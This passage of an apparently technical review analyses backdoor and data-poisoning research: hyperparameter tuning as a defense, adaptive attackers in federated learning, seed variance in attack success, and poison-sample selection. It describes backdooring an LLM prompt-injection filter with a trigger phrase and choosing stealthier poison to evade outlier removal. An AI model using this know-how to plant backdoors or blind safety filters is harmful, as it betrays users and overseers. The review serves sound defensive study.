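| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 | 3.4× |
| CelebA (is the person smiling?) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 | 3.9× |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 | 5.3× |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 | 2.5× |
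| RTE | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 | 3.9× |

At twice the original resistance point, the new settings cut the stand-in's attack success rate to almost zero on every task except ImageNet, where it fell from 70% to 25%.

The CIFAR-10 gain is the largest and the least certain. Its baseline is three images, and the paper reports no spread across repeated runs. The gain would be eightfold if the true baseline were two images and fourfold if it were four. The baseline network had trained for only ten epochs, and its 89.3% accuracy is more than five points below what a ResNet-18 reaches on CIFAR-10 with ordinary augmentation and longer training. The experiments don't show whether a fully trained network would gain as much with the same trade-off.

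The search uses a stand-in rather than a realistic attack, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested whether its benefits carry over to four realistic attacks on CIFAR-10. The resistance point rose from 0.194% to 0.588% for a single-pixel trigger, from 0.018% to 0.066% for a strong clean-label attack, from 0.256% to 0.776% for a pattern that moves and changes size, and from 0.053% to 0.143% for a trigger whose target label depends on the image's true class. These are increases of 2.7 to 3.7 times, and clean accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.5 points. Under the original settings, all four attacks needed at least three times as much poison as the stand-in, which supports using the stand-in as a lower bound on the poison an attack needs.

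Larger gains in resistance sharply reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising the stand-in's resistance point by a factor of 9.3 lowered clean accuracy by 14.8 points, and raising it by a factor of 104 lowered accuracy by 42.4 points, leaving a model that was wrong more than half of the time. Tuning can therefore force an attacker to poison a few times more data, with a loss of accuracy that many victims would accept, but it can't block an attacker who controls several percent of the data.

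The resistant settings can also lower accuracy on rare classes, which average accuracy doesn't show. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of cat pictures in CIFAR-10 from 5,000 to 500, these settings lowered accuracy on cats. The white-square example also used 500 poisoned images, and settings that stop a network from learning much from those will also stop it from learning much from 500 clean images.

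The extra computation is moderate. The four stages train 513 models, about five times as many as the accuracy search alone, and each CIFAR-10 model took eight to ten minutes to train. When the search could also change the network's architecture, on FashionMNIST, the resistance point rose by a factor of 6.9 with a loss of only 0.9 points of accuracy. The paper describes this as a small example, but it suggests that searching over training settings alone does not achieve all the resistance possible.

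### Recommended settings for federated learning

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also ran their search in federated learning, where the resistance point is the share of participants the attacker must control. On CIFAR-10, that share rose from 4% to 9%, and clean accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.4%. Their attacker could change the data on compromised devices but not the training that runs on them. Lachnit and Karame consider this attacker too weak for federated learning, where a malicious client can use any settings it likes, so they searched for honest-client settings that resist a client with that freedom.

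They tried 24 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, local epochs and batch size for each pairing of an attack (A3FL, Chameleon, DarkFed or FCBA) with a defense. The server used either no defense or one of four rules for handling suspicious updates. From the resulting Pareto frontiers they chose one configuration for all cases:

- a learning rate of 0.15, falling by 0.1% per round
- momentum of 0.9
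- weight decay of 0.0005
- 10 local epochs
- a batch size of 32

The recommended settings use the same momentum and weight decay as most attack papers. The main change is that each honest client takes 150 steps per round instead of the usual 14.

For A3FL with no defense, Lachnit and Karame report that these settings lowered ASR by up to 20.9 points and the 50% lifespan by 98.6%, from 1,000 rounds to 14. The settings also lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

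They also say that the settings require no extra computation, because the model reaches 80% clean accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. But each selected client now passes over its data ten times per round instead of twice, so reaching 80% takes 1,640 passes instead of 494. That is more than three times as much work on the clients' devices, although they send a third fewer updates.

### Attackers who re-tune

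The main objection to this tuning is that the attacker may respond. The server announces the honest clients' settings to all clients, including malicious ones, who can then adjust their own. Hiding the settings by letting each honest client pick its own doesn't work well. When Lachnit and Karame tried it, clean accuracy stayed below 25% in four of six cases.

The study tested two kinds of adaptive attacker. A greedy attacker uses the earlier sweeps to pick the best malicious value for each setting separately. A stochastic attacker searches over all malicious settings together with a genetic algorithm, which takes far more computation but can find combinations that the greedy attacker misses. One version of each attacker optimizes only for ASR, and the other also tries to keep the loss of clean accuracy within five points to avoid detection by the server.

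The next table compares two setups, both with no defense on the server. In the first, honest and malicious clients use the settings from the original attack papers. In the second, honest clients use the recommended settings and face a stochastic attacker.

| Attack | ASR, original settings | ASR, recommended settings | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
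| A3FL, attacker wants only ASR | 95.6% | 85.3% | 86.9% | 79.8% |
| A3FL, attacker also protects accuracy | 95.6% | 74.7% | 86.9% | 84.0% |
| Chameleon | 72.3% | 12.3% | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| DarkFed | 22.4% | 16.7% | 84.2% | 84.3% |
| FCBA | 52.6% | 3.4% | 63.3% | 11.6% |

The two A3FL rows show why the paper reports both a 20.9-point and a 10.3-point fall in ASR. Based on the averages in its results, the 20.9-point fall applies to an attacker who protects clean accuracy. An attacker willing to damage the model regains about half of the lost ASR, but the model loses about seven points of accuracy, which the server might notice.

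FCBA failed because it wrecked the shared model. Clean accuracy fell to 11.6%, which is close to chance, so the result is not a success for the defender. Lachnit and Karame report that the recommended settings lower ASR by 31.3 points on average without a defense, but this average includes FCBA. Without FCBA, the average reduction is about 25 points. A fairer test of FCBA uses FoolsGold, a defense that gives less weight to clients whose updates look suspiciously alike. Clean accuracy then stayed above 85%, and ASR fell from 39.4% to 23.5%.

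How much the attacker recovers depends on the attack. For Chameleon with no defense, the thorough search raised ASR only from the greedy attacker's 10.6% to 12.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. For A3FL against FoolsGold, ASR fell from 95.0% to 52.5% with the greedy attacker but only to 72.8% with the stochastic one, who recovered nearly half of the loss. Occasionally an adapted attacker beat the original result, as when Chameleon's ASR rose from 9.8% to 19.6% against Krum, a defense that keeps only the update closest to the others. Re-tuning generally recovers some of the ASR lost to the honest clients' settings, but seldom all of it. Lachnit and Karame don't report ASR under the recommended settings for an attacker who doesn't adapt, so the full size of the recovery is unknown.

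These tests favor the stochastic attacker by letting it try many configurations and see how well each one works, which a real attacker could only approximate. But they also favor the defender, because the recommended settings were chosen for the same four attacks on which they were then tested. Lachnit and Karame expect the general trends to hold for future attacks, and they found that settings tuned for each case separately came out close to the recommended ones. However, they did not test the combined settings on any other attack.

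A data-only attacker can't change the training settings but can respond to the defender's tuning by changing the poison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that a larger trigger lowers the resistance point, and they exclude attackers who compute triggers from advance knowledge of the model. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) describes the trade-off between trigger strength and poisoning rate with a "budget curve", which gives the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen ASR at each rate. An attacker who can't add more poison can use the curve to find how much stronger the trigger must be. The curve also depends on how the victim trains. In experiments on synthetic data and three image datasets, including CIFAR-10, the attacker could use a weaker trigger when the network learned its own features than when its features stayed frozen.

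Research on poisoning without a trigger, which aims to raise a model's overall error, has gone furthest in modeling both attacker and defender. The attacker chooses the poison knowing that the victim will tune its regularization afterward. Lupu (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, found that assuming fixed settings makes algorithms look less robust than they are, provided that the victim can tune on a small trusted dataset. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) found that the best strength for a penalty on squared weights can rise as the attack gets stronger. Because these results concern simpler classifiers and a different attack goal, they are better evidence that tuning can reduce backdoor success than of how much it does.

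### The victim's share of a reported ASR

The gap between the ASR in a paper's own setup and the ASR against a tuned victim measures how much of the reported figure belongs to the victim's settings:

victim's share = ASR with the published victim − ASR with the tuned victim

With no defense, the recommended settings lower A3FL's attack success by 10 to 21 points from 95.6%. They lower Chameleon's by 60 points from 72.3%, which leaves it almost at chance. Chameleon beats DarkFed by about 50 points in the original setups but trails it by about four under the recommended settings. These drops are probably underestimates, because the attacker re-tuned only against the recommended settings, and re-tuning might also have raised attack success in the original setups.

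A large share doesn't prove that a paper's settings favored the attacker. The control test compares those settings with the ones a victim would choose when tuning for clean accuracy, whereas Lachnit and Karame's recommended victim tunes for resistance as well. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's first stage produces the accuracy-tuned victim that the control test calls for, and even that victim's resistance point was 2.5 to 5.3 times lower than it could have been. But the two kinds of victim sometimes have nearly the same clean accuracy. With A3FL and FoolsGold, clean accuracy was 85.4% under the original settings and 85.5% under the recommended ones, while ASR differed by 22 points, so a victim looking only at accuracy could have ended up with either configuration.

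How far tuning lowers ASR also depends on the poisoning rate. Tuning shifts the transition range, the poisoning rates over which ASR climbs from low to high, so it changes ASR most when the attack's rate lies inside that range. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list the rates used in earlier attack papers, several of which, including BadNets, poisoned about 10% of the data. The highest resistance point they measured on CIFAR-10 after an ordinary search was 0.256%, and the resistant settings raised it only to 0.776%. An attack that poisons 10% of the data would probably still reach a high ASR against the tuned model, so the effect of tuning would be visible only if ASR were also plotted at lower poisoning rates.

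## Variation across random seeds

In the transition range, where the victim's settings matter most, changing only the random seed can also move ASR by tens of percentage points. In one experiment on poisoned LoRA adapters, Lelle trained three adapters with identical settings and five poisoned examples each. Their ASRs were 3%, 15% and 58%.

### What a seed fixes

Runs that share a seed make the same random choices during training. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists the main ones, and each can affect a backdoor:

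- **Initial weights.** A network trained from scratch starts from random weights. When researchers adapt a pretrained model, only the parts they add start out random, such as a new last layer or a LoRA adapter.
- **Data order.** Shuffling determines which examples share a batch and when the model sees each poisoned example.
- **Augmentation.** The random flips and crops determine how often the trigger survives intact.
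- **Randomness inside the network.** Dropout, for example, switches off a random selection of units at each training step.
- **Data splits.** Researchers often divide a dataset at random into training and test examples.

Backdoor experiments add one more, the choice of which samples to poison.

If several runs share one of these choices, their average depends on it. Ten runs on the same poisoned images show how well those images work, which may differ from how well the attack works on average. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* therefore recommends randomizing as many sources of variation as possible, most simply by leaving the random number generators unseeded. Unseeded runs are hard to repeat exactly, but giving each run its own seed and recording it keeps the runs both varied and repeatable.

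Researchers can also use a separate seed for each source of randomness. Earlier work on fine-tuning language models generally used one seed for both the initial weights of the new last layer and the order of the training data. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) instead used one set of seeds for the weights and another for the order, and ran every combination to separate their effects. The spread in validation performance was 20 to 30 times larger on three language tasks than on SST, a sentiment task with many more training examples. None of these models had a backdoor, so variation between seeds is not specific to attacks.

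### Test-set error and variation between models

Suppose that the trigger works on a share p of all the inputs a trained model could receive. Researchers try it on n of them and report the share that succeeded. If those inputs are a random sample, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is at most 0.5 percentage points for the 9,000 triggered test images in the CIFAR-10 example, but it can reach 6.5 points for 60 test inputs.

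This formula describes one trained model. Training again with another seed produces a different model with a different p, and the reported ASR varies for both reasons:

variance of a reported ASR = variance of p between models + average of p(1 − p)/n

A single run is enough to estimate the test-set term but not the variance between models, so a result on a large test set can look much more precise than it is. For example, an author could correctly report an ASR of 62% with a 95% interval of ±1 point, even though the next seed might give 40%.

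Testing on more inputs reduces only the error from the choice of test inputs. Training more models reduces both that error and the error from random seeds when each model gets its own test inputs. Researchers usually test every model on the same inputs, so an unusually easy or hard test set shifts all the results together.

### A jump that became a slope

Lelle's experiments show how much an attack's apparent success can differ between one seed and three. The experiments use adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open language model, into a filter that labels user prompts as benign or as prompt injections, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions. Lelle started with 546 clean training examples and added copies of injection examples with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front and the label changed to benign. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 60 test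 injections that the filter labels benign when the phrase precedes them.

The first sweep used one seed and six poison counts. ASR was 1.7% with no poisoned examples, 0% with three and five, 1.7% with 10, and 100% with 25 and 50. Since 1.7% is one test input out of 60, the backdoor appeared to go abruptly from ineffective to fully effective somewhere between 10 and 25 poisoned examples.

Lelle pointed out that one seed at such widely spaced poison counts isn't enough to tell a sharp transition from a gradual one with a lot of variation, and trained 30 more adapters, three for each count from 15 to 24. The table gives the results, with the last two columns calculated from the published figures.

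| Poison count | Mean ASR | Published standard deviation | Corrected standard deviation | Standard error from 60 test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.311 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.060 |
| 16 | 0.306 | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.059 |
| 17 | 0.394 | 0.079 | 0.097 | 0.063 |
| 18 | 0.456 | 0.139 | 0.170 | 0.064 |
| 19 | 0.561 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 0.728 | 0.171 | 0.209 | 0.057 |
| 21 | 0.789 | 0.155 | 0.190 | 0.053 |
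| 22 | 0.689 | 0.217 | 0.266 | 0.060 |
| 23 | 0.917 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| 24 | 0.939 | 0.064 | 0.078 | 0.031 |

The correction is needed because the published standard deviations were calculated by dividing the sum of squared differences by three, the number of runs. Dividing by two is usual when a few runs are used to estimate the variation across all possible runs, and it makes each figure 22% larger. Lelle's results for another trigger confirm the method, since the three scores of 0.817, 0.900 and 0.667 give the published 0.097 only with division by three.

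ASR now rises gradually instead of jumping suddenly, mainly because the poisoned-example counts are more closely spaced, not because there are more seeds. Seed 42, which also produced the 100% result at 25 poisoned examples, had an ASR of 25% at 15 and 53% at 20, so testing that seed alone at closer intervals would also have shown a gradual rise. The extra seeds show how uncertain the ASR is at each count.

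At 22 poisoned examples, the mean is 0.689 and the corrected standard deviation is 0.266. The standard error from the test set is 0.060, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variance and nearly all the rest lies between models. A 95% interval for the mean of three runs is

0.689 ± 4.30 × 0.266/√3 = 0.689 ± 0.66

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three runs give a very rough estimate of the spread. The interval runs from 3% to above 100%, so we can learn almost nothing about the average ASR at this poison count from these three runs alone. The uncorrected standard deviation would give ±0.54, which is hardly better. If the true spread is similar at each count from 18 to 22, pooling the spread over all five narrows the interval to about ±0.25.

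Chance can therefore easily explain the fall in mean ASR from 0.789 at 21 to 0.689 at 22. Because each score is a whole number of successes out of 60, only two sets of three scores fit the published mean and standard deviation at 22: 47%, 62% and 98%, or 38%, 82% and 87%. In either case, an author with one run could have reported a success rate below 50% or above 85%.

Mean clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% across these counts, with a standard deviation below two percentage points at each, so it would not have served as a warning.

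The paper's headline result, 100% attack success with 25 poisoned examples, has less support than the rest of the sweep. A later table lists it as a three-seed result, but the caption describes the result as partly extrapolated from the sweep, which stops at 24 examples. The first sweep has only one adapter at 25. At 24, the published figures imply scores of 85%, 97% and 100%. Three seeds at 25 would probably have averaged well above 90%, but the data don't show that all three would have reached 100%.

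The best seed is also more relevant than the average for this attacker, who can test the adapter before publishing it. At 20 poisoned examples, seed 42 scored 53%, and the only scores for the other two seeds that fit the published statistics are 70% and 95%. An attacker who trained these three adapters would publish the one that scored 95%. Lelle puts the threshold for a reliable attack at 23 poisoned examples, which is right for an attacker who trains once, but one who trains several adapters could probably succeed with fewer.

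### One seed, three changes

Lelle attributes the spread between 18 and 22 to the choice of poisoned examples, and concludes that some random draws of 22 injections produce an effective backdoor while others don't. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because changing the seed changes the choice of poisoned examples, the adapter's initial weights and the order of the training data together. Attributing the spread to the examples would require runs that redraw them and hold the other two fixed.

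There is some evidence that the seed also matters through the initial weights or the data order. Lelle tried to detect backdoors from the adapters' weights, using a score for how unevenly the weight changes are distributed across the adapter. This score separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly on the 1.5B model. On the 7B model it did only somewhat better than chance, because it depended more on the seed than on the poison. Every adapter from seed 1 scored lower than every adapter from seed 2, whether it was trained on 15 poisoned examples or none. Clean adapters have no poisoned examples, so the difference between seeds must come from the initial weights or the data order. This result is about weights rather than ASR, but it shows that the seed changes the adapter substantially even without poison.

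Lelle also describes seed 42 as a lucky seed with relatively high attack success in the transition range. The sweep contradicts this. At 20 poisoned examples, seed 42 had the lowest ASR of the three, and at 15 it was also below the mean. (Another table gives its ASR at 20 as 0.667 instead of 0.53, but no pair of scores for the other seeds would then fit the published mean and standard deviation.) Seed 42 does look lucky in some of the other experiments:

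| Model | Trigger | Poison count | ASR with seed 42 | ASR with the other two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | RFC phrase | 20 | 53% | 70% and 95% (inferred) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | A longer phrase in common words | 25 | 67% | 82% and 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | RFC phrase | 5 | 58% | 3% and 15% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RFC phrase | 25 | 72–90% | 27–30% and 88–97% |

Seed 42 is the worst of the three seeds in two rows, the best in one, and in the middle or close to the best in the other. This variation is expected, because a seed only fixes a set of random choices, whose effects depend on the model, the poison count and the trigger.

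Lelle lists a single-seed result among the paper's main contributions: five poisoned examples gave 58% attack success on the 7B model, compared with 0% on the 1.5B model. The 58% comes from seed 42 and is more than twice the three-seed mean of 26%. The larger model is probably still easier to backdoor, since its attack success averaged 85% at 10 poisoned examples.

The ranges in the Llama row come from testing the same adapters twice without retraining, so part of the variation in a reported ASR can come from the evaluation procedure. Lelle attributes the discrepancies to one to three test inputs out of 60, but for seed 42 the gap between 72% and 90% is 11 inputs. Similarly, the 1.5B adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples scored 73% on 30 triggered inputs after scoring 100% on the full test set. All 30 should have succeeded if they came from that test set, so either the inputs or the procedure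 must have been different.

### Why the spread peaks in the transition range

ASR can't go below 0% or above 100%, which limits how much it can vary when its average is close to either end. Any number x between 0 and 1 satisfies x² ≤ x. If a group of runs has mean ASR m, the mean of the squared ASRs is therefore at most m, and the variance, which is the mean of the squares minus m², is at most m − m². So

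standard deviation ≤ √(m(1 − m))

The standard deviation of attack success rate across seeds can be at most 50 percentage points when the mean is 50%, and about 10 points when the mean is 99%. An attack with a mean success rate near 100% will therefore have a small spread even if its training is unstable.

A set of runs reaches the limit only if every run either fails or succeeds completely. The five-seed result in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, 0.277 ± 0.352, reaches about 80% of the limit, which fits the earlier inference that four runs failed and one succeeded. Lelle's adapters at 22 poisoned examples reach about half of it.

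The position of a run on the ASR curve explains why the actual spread is so large in the middle. Some seeds select more effective examples or show them to the model at better moments, which has much the same effect as adding a few poisoned examples. Other seeds have the opposite effect. Each run therefore behaves as if its poison count were slightly higher or lower than the stated one, and

spread in ASR ≈ steepness of the ASR curve × spread in effective poison count

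In Lelle's sweep, mean ASR rose from 39% at 17 poisoned examples to 92% at 23, or almost nine points per example. The pooled standard deviation across seeds was 19 points for 18 to 22 examples, so changing the seed had about the same effect as adding or removing two poisoned examples out of 20. Where the curve is flat, adding or removing two examples would have almost no effect. At 23 and 24 examples, the pooled standard deviation was only six points.

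These figures support a general peak in the transition range, but they don't show where it is. Lelle puts it at 22, where the standard deviation is highest, but a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. The variance at 22 is almost 16 times the variance at 19, and even that difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) shows the flat end of the curve. It retrained four attacks on CIFAR-10 with five seeds each and 5% of the training images (2,500) poisoned. For BadNets, Blend (which overlays a faint image as the trigger) and BppAttack, ASR varied by less than half a percentage point across seeds. The paper leaves the fourth attack, WaNet, out of that statement, and adds that several other measurements change only slightly between seeds as long as the backdoor is successfully implanted. So WaNet's ASR probably varied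 more, which would mean that 5% is well past the transition range for some attacks but not all.

Models with nearly identical ASRs can still differ in other ways. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, two of the measures used for the traces a backdoor leaves in a network varied by about 17% across the same seeds.

A mid-range ASR doesn't always come with a large spread. Lelle also trained adapters at rank 8 instead of 16, which limits how complex a change the adapter can make to the model. With 25 poisoned examples, the rank 8 adapters had a mean ASR of 53%, and the three seeds differed by only two test inputs out of 60. The smaller adapter may have reached the limit of what it could learn, so that better or worse examples made little difference. Three runs can also give similar results by chance, as they apparently did at 19 poisoned examples with rank 16.

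The stopping point can add to the variation between seeds. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) found that the ASR of one attack, BAEVFL, fluctuated substantially from epoch to epoch on the Vehicle dataset and was highly sensitive to the seed. A researcher who runs several seeds but reports only the best epoch of each would therefore understate the variation.

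### Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning

Training large models many times is expensive, so studies of language models tend to use few seeds. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models, using three seeds for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of clean data and number of poisoned documents. Their backdoor makes a model produce gibberish after the trigger, and their plots show the average, highest and lowest results across the three seeds. With only three seeds, showing the highest and lowest results is more informative than a standard deviation because a failed run remains visible.

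They report that attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, while attacks with 250 succeeded at every model size. Eight of the 24 combinations used 250 documents, with three models each, for a total of 24 models. If all 24 attacks succeeded, and if the models are similar enough to count together, the chance that a new seed would fail is probably below 12%. The claim that 250 documents are enough is therefore well supported. However, they tested nothing between 100 and 250, so they missed the range where attacks begin to succeed, much as Lelle's first sweep did. The experiments can't show how much the seed matters in that range, or whether the exact number of documents needed is the same for every model size.

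The fine-tuning experiments, which need less compute, do cover the transition range. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Souly and colleagues trained five models per setting, plotted every one and highlighted the median. Plotting every run matters because the median attack success of five runs can be high even when two of them fail.

For the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor that switches the language to German, most settings with 1,000 or 10,000 training samples had two runs. With 1,000 samples, settings with 30 to 60 poisoned samples had a third run because the variance was higher there, as the steepness argument predicts. With 100,000 samples, cost limited the experiment to two runs at 40, 50 and 60 poisoned samples and one run everywhere else. The finding that ASR passes 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whatever the dataset size, therefore rests on one to three runs per point, with the fewest for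 the largest dataset. This is strong evidence that 100 times as much clean data does not require 100 times as much poison, but it is too coarse to rule out a modest increase, such as from 55 samples to 75.

### Contrastive models

An older study, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), used far more computation on repeated runs. It attacked models trained on three million captioned images. These models learn to represent each image and its caption with similar lists of numbers, and can then classify an image by finding the class description that fits best. The attacker adds a small checkerboard patch to a few images and gives them captions that mention the target class.

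To measure attack success rate (ASR), one group of researchers trained 32 models for each poisoning rate. They reported an ASR of 50% when 0.01% of the images (300) were poisoned. If each model counts as one trial, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/32), or about nine points. Because the sample size is the number of models, this standard error includes variation between models, which one based on test inputs would miss. But training the models for three poisoning rates took nearly 10,000 GPU hours, too much to repeat for every question they wanted to study.

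For the remaining experiments, they replaced ASR with a steadier measure called the backdoor z-score:

z = (average similarity of two pictures with the patch − average similarity of two ordinary pictures) / standard deviation of the similarity between ordinary pictures

In one of Carlini and Terzis's models, two ordinary pictures typically had a similarity of 0.1 and two pictures with the patch had 0.78, which is five standard deviations higher. (The paper's formula divides by the variance, but this example works only with the standard deviation.) This z-score measures how strongly the patch affects the model, not just whether the model chooses the attacker's class, so each model provides more information. They could therefore use eight models per setting instead of 32, and they compared five poisoning rates and two ways of placing the patch in 80 runs.

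The z-score reduces measurement noise, but models trained under the same settings can still differ. Carlini and Terzis found such differences when they varied model size. Models with one million parameters never learned the backdoor. With five million parameters, some models had a z-score of 5.4 and others 0.3. With 30 million, every model scored between 5.1 and 5.9. As when the poison count varied, the spread was largest between consistent failure and consistent success.

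| Study | Runs per setting | Spread when the attack is borderline | Spread when the attack is saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle, 1.5B model | 3 | Standard deviation of about 19 points | About 6 points |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 3 | Not tested | Every model size backdoored with 250 documents |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 to 3 | "Higher variance", with no figure | No figure |
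| *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* | 5 | Possibly WaNet, with no figure | Under 0.5 points for three attacks |
| Carlini and Terzis, model size | 8 | z-score from 0.3 to 5.4 | z-score from 5.1 to 5.9 |

The studies measure success in different ways, so the sizes of their spreads aren't directly comparable. Only Lelle's study reports a standard deviation of ASR on both sides of the boundary, and it used three runs per point and 60 test inputs. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size, and it isn't safe to assume the 19-point figure holds for another model or attack.

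## Which samples are poisoned and which classes are targeted

In most backdoor experiments, the random seed determines which samples the attacker poisons. A real attacker who can see the training set can instead pick the samples that make the most effective poison, and in many attacks can also pick the target class.

### Why some samples make better poison

Suppose that one of the 500 images relabeled "airplane" in the white-square example shows an ordinary frog and another shows a pale bird in the sky. The bird already looks a little like an airplane, so the network can fit its new label while relying only slightly on the square. To fit the frog's new label, the network has to give the square enough weight to override strong evidence of a frog. The frog image is more useful to the attacker because most test images are also easy to recognize, and the trigger has to override strong evidence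 in those images too.

In a clean-label attack, images that are easy to classify make weak poison. The network can learn to label an easily recognized airplane from its wings, so it learns little about the square trigger. This is why Turner and colleagues made their poisoned images harder to classify. In both clean-label and dirty-label attacks, the best poison is an image whose assigned label is hard to fit without the trigger. In a dirty-label attack, this is often an image that a clean model classifies easily.

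Forgetting events are one way to measure how hard a sample is to learn. They occur when a network misclassifies a training example that it classified correctly earlier in training. If the network keeps forgetting a poisoned sample, it hasn't found an easy way to fit the label, and each time it relearns the sample, it strengthens the link between trigger and label.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple geometric model to show why a typical image can be better poison than an ambiguous one. It analyzes a support vector machine, which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Each class fills a disc of radius r. The attacker takes one image from the first class, adds a trigger that shifts it a distance ε toward the second class, and gives it the second class's label.

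Let D be the distance from the poisoned image to the center of its original class. If the poisoned image is the closest one to that class with the other label, the boundary settles halfway between the image and the edge of the disc, at a distance of (D + r)/2 from the center. At test time, the trigger shifts every image in the first class by ε. When the shift points straight at the boundary, ASR rises with

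ε − (D + r)/2

A smaller D therefore gives a higher ASR. With r = 1 and ε = 1.5, poisoning an image near the middle of its class might give D = 1.2. The boundary is then 1.1 from the center, and about 75% of the triggered images cross it. Poisoning an image near the edge that faces the other class might give D = 2.4. The boundary is then 1.7 from the center, and only about 37% cross it.

This advantage has a limit. If the trigger is too weak to move the image out of its own class, no boundary can separate the image from its neighbors, and the classifier ignores it as a labeling error. The attacker then needs more poisoned images. The model has two round classes and one poisoned image, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't predict ASR for a real network.

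### Selection by forgetting events and by confidence

In 2022, Xia and colleagues proposed the filtering-and-updating strategy (FUS), which selects poisoned samples based on forgetting events. The attacker starts with a random set of poisoned samples, trains a surrogate model (a stand-in for the victim's), and counts how often the model forgets each sample. The attacker then discards the samples with few forgetting events, draws random replacements, and repeats the process.

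He and colleagues wanted to make poison harder to detect. They noticed that randomly chosen poisoned images form a separate cluster in a network's internal representations, where defenses can find them as outliers. Their method, confidence-driven boundary sampling (CBS), trains a surrogate on clean data and poisons the images for which

|confidence in the true class − confidence in the target class| ≤ 0.2

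These images lie close to the boundary between their own class and the target class, so they stand out less after the attacker relabels them. By the argument above, they should also make weaker poison.

They compared the two methods with random selection by poisoning 0.2% of the training set, or 100 images on CIFAR-10. They trained the victim models from scratch for 200 epochs and ran each experiment five times. The table gives mean ASR in percent, with standard errors, for ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10. The two adaptive attacks add samples that help hide the poison.

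| Attack | Defense | Random | FUS | CBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | None | 99.9 ± 0.2 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 93.6 ± 0.3 |
| Blend | None | 89.7 ± 1.6 | 93.1 ± 1.4 | 86.5 ± 0.6 |
| Adaptive Blend | None | 76.5 ± 1.8 | 78.4 ± 1.2 | 73.6 ± 0.6 |
| Adaptive Patch | None | 97.5 ± 1.2 | 98.6 ± 0.9 | 95.1 ± 0.8 |
| BadNets | Outlier removal | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 4.7 ± 0.2 | 20.2 ± 0.3 |
| Blend | Outlier removal | 43.7 ± 3.4 | 42.6 ± 1.7 | 55.7 ± 0.9 |

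Without a defense, FUS gives a small but consistent gain over random selection. Most of the individual gains could be noise. The gain for Blend, for example, is 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.1. But in the paper's 28 main comparisons without a defense, which cover several attacks, two datasets and two victim networks, FUS beat random selection 27 times and tied once. The average gain was 1.9 points and the largest was 4.6.

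These figures don't show how many fewer poisoned samples an attack needs with FUS, because the experiments used only one poisoning rate. That number depends on how steeply ASR rises as poisoned samples are added. In the steep part of Lelle's sweep, each additional poisoned sample added almost nine points, so a two-point gain is equivalent to adding less than one sample. On a flatter part of the curve, the same gain could be equivalent to adding many.

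CBS had a lower ASR than random selection in all 28 comparisons, by three points on average. This fits the geometric model, and He and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between effectiveness and stealth. The order usually reverses when the victim uses a defense. After outlier removal, BadNets had almost no success with random selection but reached 20% with CBS. A paper that measured only undefended ASR would therefore rank CBS last of the three, even though it usually ranks first against defended victims.

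CBS also seems to reduce the variation between runs. Given one surrogate model, it always picks the same images, while random selection can draw a new set each time. For Blend on ResNet-18, the standard error was 1.6 points with random selection and 0.6 with CBS. If the redrawn images explain this difference, they account for more than 80% of the variance between runs with random selection. Five runs are too few to measure variance well, but the standard error was also smaller with CBS in six of the eight comparisons where the attack only poisoned data, the victim was trained from scratch and no defense was used. The two exceptions were for BadNets, where random selection already had an ASR above 99%.

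Choosing good samples is fair under the control test when the attacker could really do it. FUS and CBS both train a surrogate on the clean training set, so the attacker needs access to that set and the ability to alter any image in it. FUS trains the surrogate for ten rounds of 60 epochs, three times as much training as the victim's own run, while CBS trains it for 60 epochs. Someone who uploads a few photographs to a public collection can choose only among those photographs. Because of this limit, He et al. also tested attackers who can poison only part of the dataset.

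### Ranking samples with a clean model

BackdoorBench includes a comparison of random selection with three alternatives. Each of these first trains a model on clean data and then uses its confidence scores to rank the training images:

- **Least confidence** selects the images with the lowest score for the correct class.
- **Maximum entropy** selects the images whose scores are spread most evenly over all the classes.
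- **Minimum margin** selects the images with the smallest gap between the two highest scores.

Suppose the model gives one frog picture a score of 0.48 for frog and 0.45 for airplane, with the remaining 0.07 spread over the other eight classes. It gives a second picture 0.40 for frog and about 0.07 for each of the other nine classes. Least confidence and maximum entropy both rank the second picture higher, while minimum margin ranks the first higher.

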